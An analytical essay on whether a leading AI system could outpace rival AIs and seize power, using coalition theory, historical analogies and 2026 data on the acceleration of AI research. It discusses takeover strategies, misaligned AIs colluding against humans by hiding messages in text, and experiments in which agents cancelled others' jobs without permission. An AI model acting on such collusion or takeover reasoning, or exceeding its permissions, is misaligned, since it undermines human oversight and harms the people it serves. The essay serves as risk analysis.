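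The leader can also make a deal with some of its rivals. If the side with more total strength always won, the leader would need only two of the five, because the three of them would have a strength of 2.8 against 2.7 for the rest. The two might worry that the leader would turn on them next. But the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that under simple majority rule a coalition of three can hold together, while a coalition of two generally can't. In a group of three, any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it would then be alone with the stronger. A group of five nearly equal rivals doesn't have this protection, because three of them could eliminate the other two and then stay together. On this reasoning, the leader and two rivals would make a more stable coalition than the five rivals without the leader.

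Threatened countries have a better chance of surviving in a different model, by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, which Bloch describes. Any group with more than half of the total resources can take what the others have, but a threatened country can try to break up the group by offering one of its members a better deal. A country survives if some winning coalition would lose without it. All five rivals in the running example meet this condition, so none would disappear. The result holds only if governments care more about surviving than about conquering and have enough time to bargain.

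Cortés's local allies helped him destroy the Mexica empire and then came under Spanish rule themselves, so a rival AI system has some reason to distrust a generous offer from a stronger partner. But it may still accept if it expects the other rivals to.

Finally, the leader can attack before the others agree on anything. In the earlier example based on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, five rivals that divided the work perfectly had a defense ready seven days before the leader could attack. They can therefore spend up to a week deciding who does what. If they take longer, the leader wins, as it would against each of them alone. AI systems could settle the technical details in minutes, but competing companies might take months to approve exchanging their most valuable secrets.

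### Napoleon and the balance of power

France fought seven coalitions of European states between 1792 and 1815, and the first five failed. The coalition of 1805 shows most of the problems. Prussia stayed out, and Napoleon tempted it toward his side with the German state of Hanover. He trapped an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians could reach it, then defeated the Russians and the remaining Austrians at Austerlitz. In 1806 Prussia finally fought, and Napoleon crushed its army while its Russian allies were still far away. Russia changed sides the following year. When Austria tried again in 1809, neither Prussia nor Russia helped it, and both Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. Napoleon was able to defeat these countries in detail, as a fleet can defeat groups of enemy ships separately.

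The sixth coalition won in 1814, after Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia. Its members had also learned to cooperate. In 1813 they agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself and attack his less able marshals until they could bring all their forces together. In 1814 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each promised 150,000 soldiers and agreed not to make peace separately. Britain also paid the other three.

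The allies soon quarreled over the territory they had won. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, their recent enemy, against Prussia and Russia. Napoleon returned from exile two months later, and the allies reunited to beat him at Waterloo.

The coalitions against France won in the end, which supports the view that rivals would check a leading AI. But winning took more than twenty years, and they could do it only because the losers survived their defeats. Austria made peace after defeats in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809 and still had a state and an army in 1813. A leading AI system that understood this history wouldn't let a beaten rival keep its data centers.

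Europe may also have been unusually good at resisting domination. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) studied eight cases from more than 2,000 years of history, mostly from outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency for states to balance against a leading power. Sometimes states did so, and sometimes one state came to dominate the rest. The outcome depended a good deal on whether a conqueror could govern what it took and use it to conquer more, and on whether new powers entered from outside.

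The closest parallel to the running example is ancient China, where one state faced six main rivals. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered all six, one after another. They had formed alliances against it before, but Qin broke these up with bribes, threats and separate deals. Qi, the last to fall, had stood by while Qin conquered the others. A leading AI system could gain even more from conquest than Qin did, because it could use the computers it captured.

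### Would the AI systems side with each other?

Besides fighting the leader or staying out, the rivals could join it at humanity's expense. Some people hope to prevent this by playing misaligned systems off against each other. They argue that systems with different goals have no loyalty to one another, so each should be willing to report another's plot in return for a reward.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems don't need loyalty to conspire. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict whether the others would keep a deal. They might inspect one another's code, or agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of all their goals. They could also communicate without people noticing by hiding messages in ordinary text.

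The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that powerful parties that hate each other often cooperate against weaker ones because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The tribe makes one power a reasonable offer, but before their next meeting that power has met its enemy many times and received a better offer.

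The argument is strongest where people can't follow what AI systems say to each other. It is weaker if people control the computers and can reward a system that exposes a plot. A commenter on the essay also objected that some systems will partly share human values and could unite around humanity's interests. The misaligned systems might then have to form their own alliance, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War.

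The blogger titotal, who played the handicap games against Stockfish, expects such alliances to break down because the systems' goals would conflict. A system that aims to fill the universe with paperclips is the enemy of one that aims to fill it with pencils, and even a new version of the same system may be a threat to the old one. Each system can wait and grow stronger, but more competitors may appear in the meantime. If they multiply faster than its own chances improve, its best option is to attack at once, even with a 1% chance of success. titotal therefore expects a series of failed attacks that would warn people of the danger. titotal also expects the other systems to unite against any system that comes close to winning, perhaps with human help.

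To illustrate why cooperation fails, titotal supposes that two systems get 50 points each if both wait and 20 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. Each system then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if a surprise attack earned 49 points instead of 51, each system would do best to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. A surprise attack could plausibly be worth less than mutual waiting if the systems can detect preparations for an attack, or can divide the universe instead of fighting over it.

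The outcome therefore depends on whether AI systems can make binding agreements, which could help people or hurt them. If they can't, the five rivals will have trouble uniting against the leader, and all six will have trouble uniting against people. If they can, they will no longer free-ride or fight over the prize, but they will also have much less reason to fight the leader. Bloch notes that an alliance of everyone often emerges in models that allow it, because the members can share the prize without wasting resources on conflict. An agreement among all six systems would be attractive for the same reason, and nothing in the theory guarantees people a share.

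### Experiments with AI agents

Two experiments from late 2026 tested how well current AI systems cooperate when they have no enemy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents, all running on the same Anthropic model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the single agents and the teams each built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. None could do both, so each program showed which goal its builders had put first.

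With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most 5 for the others. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

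Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it was missing patients, they often treated the problem as somebody else's. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. (The explanation worked less well for the news task.)

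Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The teams' safety score rose by 26 points when one programmer was responsible for the whole program's safety and was allowed to change anyone's work, and by 32 points when the safety requirements were also written down.

The agents in these teams had the same goals and no secrets from one another, so the study can't show whether competitors would cooperate. It does suggest that wanting to cooperate isn't enough. If five companies each assume that another is watching the leader, perhaps none of them will watch it. A coalition could put one member in charge of watching, but a company is much less likely than a programmer to let someone else change its work.

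*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents whose users wanted different things, a setup closer to a coalition of rivals. In 77 scenarios where the users had to share something scarce, it compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

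| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on in time, but the agent that placed the order often hadn't read it yet. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

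In larger teams, a larger share of agents did nothing. When the computing budget had four users, 66% of agents running Claude Sonnet 5 took some action, but with sixteen users only 10% did. For one of OpenAI's models, participation fell from 82% to 25%. Agents also interfered with each other. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen canceled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, although runs where this happened usually produced more value overall.

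Most of these failures had simple remedies, which is some reason for optimism about a coalition. In the computing task, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a team leader that knew to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70% to 95%. Paliskara and colleagues warn that when agents simply meet in a shared workspace, nobody may be able to appoint a leader or instruct everyone. Rival AI companies are usually in that situation. They also have more to gain by cheating than agents sharing a calendar do, but a threat to their survival would give them a much stronger reason to cooperate.

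### If only some rivals take part

The next table shows the running example recalculated for coalitions of different sizes, assuming perfect pooling among the rivals that fight the leader. The remaining rivals stay out in the middle column and join the leader in the last column.

| Rivals that fight the leader | Leader's chance if the rest are neutral | Chance of the leader's side if the rest join it |
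|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 22% | 35% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 2 | 36% | 67% |
| 1 | 53% | 84% |

The coalition loses little if one or two rivals stay neutral. It loses much more if they join the leader, because each one also adds to the leader's strength. If two join, the leader has slightly better than even odds of winning.

The reliability of past alliances gives a rough idea of how many rivals might fight the leader. Bloch cites an early study in which only 27% of allies kept their commitments when war came. Later researchers checked what each treaty had required and put the figure at about 75%. If each of the five rivals independently has a 75% chance of fighting and the others stay neutral, the leader wins 24% of the time, not much more than the 18% it would have against all five. If the chance is 27%, the leader wins 54% of the time, and in about one case in five no rival fights.

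These averages assume that each rival decides independently, which is generous. A rival that sees two others back out has less reason to fight, so the averages understate the chance that a coalition holds together completely or collapses completely. Countries that signed a treaty had also promised to help, while the leading AI companies have no such agreement with each other.

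## Can a small lead grow before rivals respond?

The leader's margin may not stay at 18 points while the rivals decide whether to fight. AI systems keep improving, so people usually describe a developer's lead as a length of time, namely how long the others will take to reach the level the leader has now. If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months makes the leader

2^(L/T)

times as capable as its rivals.

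| Doubling time | Ratio from a three-month lead | Lead needed to be five times as capable | Lead in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 13.9 months | 28 days |
| 3 months | 2 | 7 months | 14 days |
| 1 month | 8 | 2.3 months | 5 days |

The leader must be five times as capable as each rival to evenly match five rivals that pool their capabilities perfectly. Reaching that ratio takes about 2.3 doublings, so a three-month lead is enough only if capability doubles every 39 days or faster.

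The formula requires a quantity that doubles, and nobody measures general strength in such a unit. The closest measure is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that this length doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a system with a three-month lead could do tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals could. It wouldn't necessarily be 1.8 times as strong in a contest, because the decisiveness exponent could be above or below 1.

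### Does a lead stay the same length when progress speeds up?

Suppose AI systems take over more of the research and the doubling time falls from six months to one. The effect on a three-month lead depends on who benefits from the faster research. If each company relies on its own systems, every rival stays three months behind on the same path, and the ratio between the leader and its rivals grows from 1.4 to about 8. If the leader sells its systems to everyone, the rivals speed up at the same time. They reach the leader's present level six times as fast, so the lead shrinks to two weeks and the ratio stays at 1.4.

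Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a decisive strategic advantage assumes something close to the first case. Kokotajlo argues that even if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, leaks and spying won't speed up as much, because they will still depend on the same kinds of people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. Investors also wouldn't demand profits 10 to 100 times sooner, so a company could live off their money for perhaps five years without selling anything that reveals its discoveries.

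Kokotajlo uses a toy model to answer the usual objection that, to pull ahead, one project would have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project publishes some of its innovations and keeps the rest secret. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most secret innovations is ahead.

For example, suppose the leader makes ten discoveries a month, each of five rivals makes nine, and all of them publish half. After a year they have published 330 discoveries. The leader has kept another 60 secret, and each rival has kept 54. The leader can therefore use 390 discoveries, more than the 384 each rival can use, although it made only 18% of the total.

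This answers the objection, but a lead of 390 discoveries to 384 is less than 2%. If nobody published anything, the leader would have 120 discoveries to each rival's 108 and would stay 11% ahead for as long as the rates didn't change. If publication continued and the five rivals also shared their secrets with one another, each rival would have 600 discoveries to the leader's 390.

Kokotajlo doubts that rivals would manage to pool their AI research, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than trade is. He adds that a successful coalition could itself gain a decisive advantage. That is a fair reply to people who think nobody could gain one, but the advantage would then go to the coalition rather than the original leader.

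The ratio grows only if discoveries speed up further discoveries. Kokotajlo leaves this out of the toy model but expects it to widen the gap very quickly. To see how, suppose a company's rate of progress rises with the square root of its AI's capability, and the leader's capability now doubles every three months. In the running example, the leader stays two weeks ahead of each rival throughout.

| Months from now | Leader's capability relative to each rival |
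|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 |
| 7.5 | 2 |
| 8.3 | 5 |

By the end of the table, each rival is more than 100 times as capable as at the start, but still only a fifth as capable as the leader. Most of the growth in the ratio comes in the last few weeks, so rivals that waited until the gap was worrying would have little time left to act. The calculation can't stay valid for much longer, because capability would become infinite before the end of the ninth month. Without this feedback, the gap grows far more slowly. If the leader's capability doubled every three months and its rivals progressed 90% as fast, the leader would take about five and a half years to go from 1.1 times their capability to five times.

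In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and leaks and sales cut a one-year lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. By his standard, a decisive lead must equal about 30 years, so a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

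After publishing the post, Kokotajlo added a note that he planned a significantly improved version because of feedback, especially from Christiano. He still worried about short leads in 2025, when he told Buterin that a six-month lead was probably too much and that he would prefer several companies to be within three months of the leader. If capability doubled every three months, a six-month lead would make the leader four times as capable as its rivals, and a three-month lead would make it twice as capable. If capability doubled every month, a three-month lead would make it eight times as capable, which exceeds the fivefold ratio.

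### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had unusually good access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

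If rivals stay the same number of months behind, doubling the pace of progress squares the capability ratio. The running example's 11% lead would become 23%.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions. The index also covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times.

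Making progress twice as fast requires a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the calculation in steps:

- Capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Improving algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labor, so the company needs four to nine times as much labor.
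- Researchers find the easy improvements first, which raises the requirement over time. Cotra's rough guess is that it is now about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The square root also limits how much a small lead helps. If the leader's AI made its researchers 11% more productive than a rival's, the leader's algorithms would improve only about 5% faster. The rival could make up the difference by using 11% more computing power for experiments.

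*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI systems can save some of that computing power by choosing better experiments. Twenty models attempted eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them every time so that coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. The standard for comparison was the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the experts (with a wide confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run.

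The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores still double only every 14.6 months. At these rates, a three-month lead makes a system twice as efficient but only 15% better in final performance. The models seem to be improving much faster in how quickly they reach a given result than in how good their final results are. Quicker research would still help a leader that was short of chips.

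A third kind of evidence comes from figures OpenAI has published on *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

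gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research bore fruit at once. If so, the sharp fall reflects a company catching up on delayed work, and it may not continue.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and reward. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that loss leaves this stage out. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*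 (2026) reports METR's tentative suggestion that models also differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while broader measures of capability didn't.

The evidence for compounding is weakest where research depends on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended work to METR's tests. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. A leader could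 therefore run experiments very quickly and still waste many of them on unpromising ideas.

### How rivals catch up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks that Anthropic's recent speed-up may be a delayed version of one OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company has had one such speed-up, and Anthropic's let it catch up with OpenAI.

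A company that doubles its pace a year before its rival gains a lead equal to a year of progress at the old pace. Once the rival doubles its pace too, the lead stops growing and equals six months of progress at the new pace. On this reading, a breakthrough gives its discoverer a large but temporary head start. But the data are sparse, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that Anthropic's scores also fit a sudden jump when it moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

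Rivals can learn from a leader by reading its published research, hiring its staff or stealing its files. They can also train their own models on the outputs of a better one, which is called *distillation*. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best system private, but it then loses the income from selling it. A rival that stole a trained model could erase a lead of several months in a day. AI might make such theft easier, though Kokotajlo was unsure whether it would help spies more than the people trying to stop them.

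Hardware also limits how far a leader can get ahead. Second Thoughts' older essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* compares a researcher waiting for experiments to a worker on an assembly line, who can't work faster than the line moves. A million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time waiting for results. If the leader and its rivals buy similar numbers of chips from the same suppliers, all of them will face this limit. But a leader that used its early profits to buy up the supply of chips would add a lead in quantity to its lead in quality, and rivals couldn't undo that by hiring its staff or reading its papers.

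Companies are already deciding what to hide. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Secrecy also makes it hard for rivals to tell how much time they have. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

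### How far apart are the leading developers?

The top companies have normally scored close together on public tests. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 152. The margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro alone ran from 151.5 to 158.4, so the two models may have been equally capable. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in the fall of 2026 was also two points, and their successors were roughly tied.

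The best score rose from 154 to 166 in a little under a year, or about one point a month, so a two-point gap is about two months of progress. A two-month lead would make the leader 1.3 times as capable as the next company if capability doubled every six months, and 1.6 times as capable if it doubled every three months. The leader would be five times as capable only if capability doubled every 26 days.

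*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag were six months and capability doubled every three months, the leader would be four times as capable as a coalition member relying on open models. The coalition might still gain from such members, because they can run the models on their own computers even if every leading company cuts them off.

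Public scores leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, which is about a month of progress, or less than three weeks at the faster recent pace that dprkay uses. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several reasons why Anthropic might not have released it, including a worry that doing so would speed up others. A leader could be a few weeks ahead in general and much further ahead at research, the ability most likely to make its lead grow.

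### From better software to real power

Even a large lead in the laboratory takes time to become a lead in factories, armies or political influence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will transform society but argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace more than how fast AI improves. They contrast this with the view, common among heads of AI companies, that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

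If they are right, the leader's power wouldn't double every month even if its capability did. A company that designed a much better robot would still need land, permits, suppliers and customers, and its rivals could improve their own designs while it built a factory. Davidson gave a similar reason for thinking a six-month lead was safe.

Slow organizations can also hurt the defenders. Suppose the lead is three months and the defense takes six. By Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, the leader has nine months to prepare, so an attack that required two years of building robots would come too late. But an attack on software might take only one month to prepare. If hospitals and power companies took six months to install the repairs, the attack would succeed even if the attacker had no lead.

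The argument about organizations is therefore strongest for takeovers that need a lot of cooperation or construction, and weakest for attacks a system can carry out over the internet. It also assumes that people keep making the important decisions, but a company under pressure from competitors might let its AI make them to save time. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, preparing defenses in advance shortens the time rivals need to respond after the leader pulls ahead, so it can work even when nobody knows how long the lead is.
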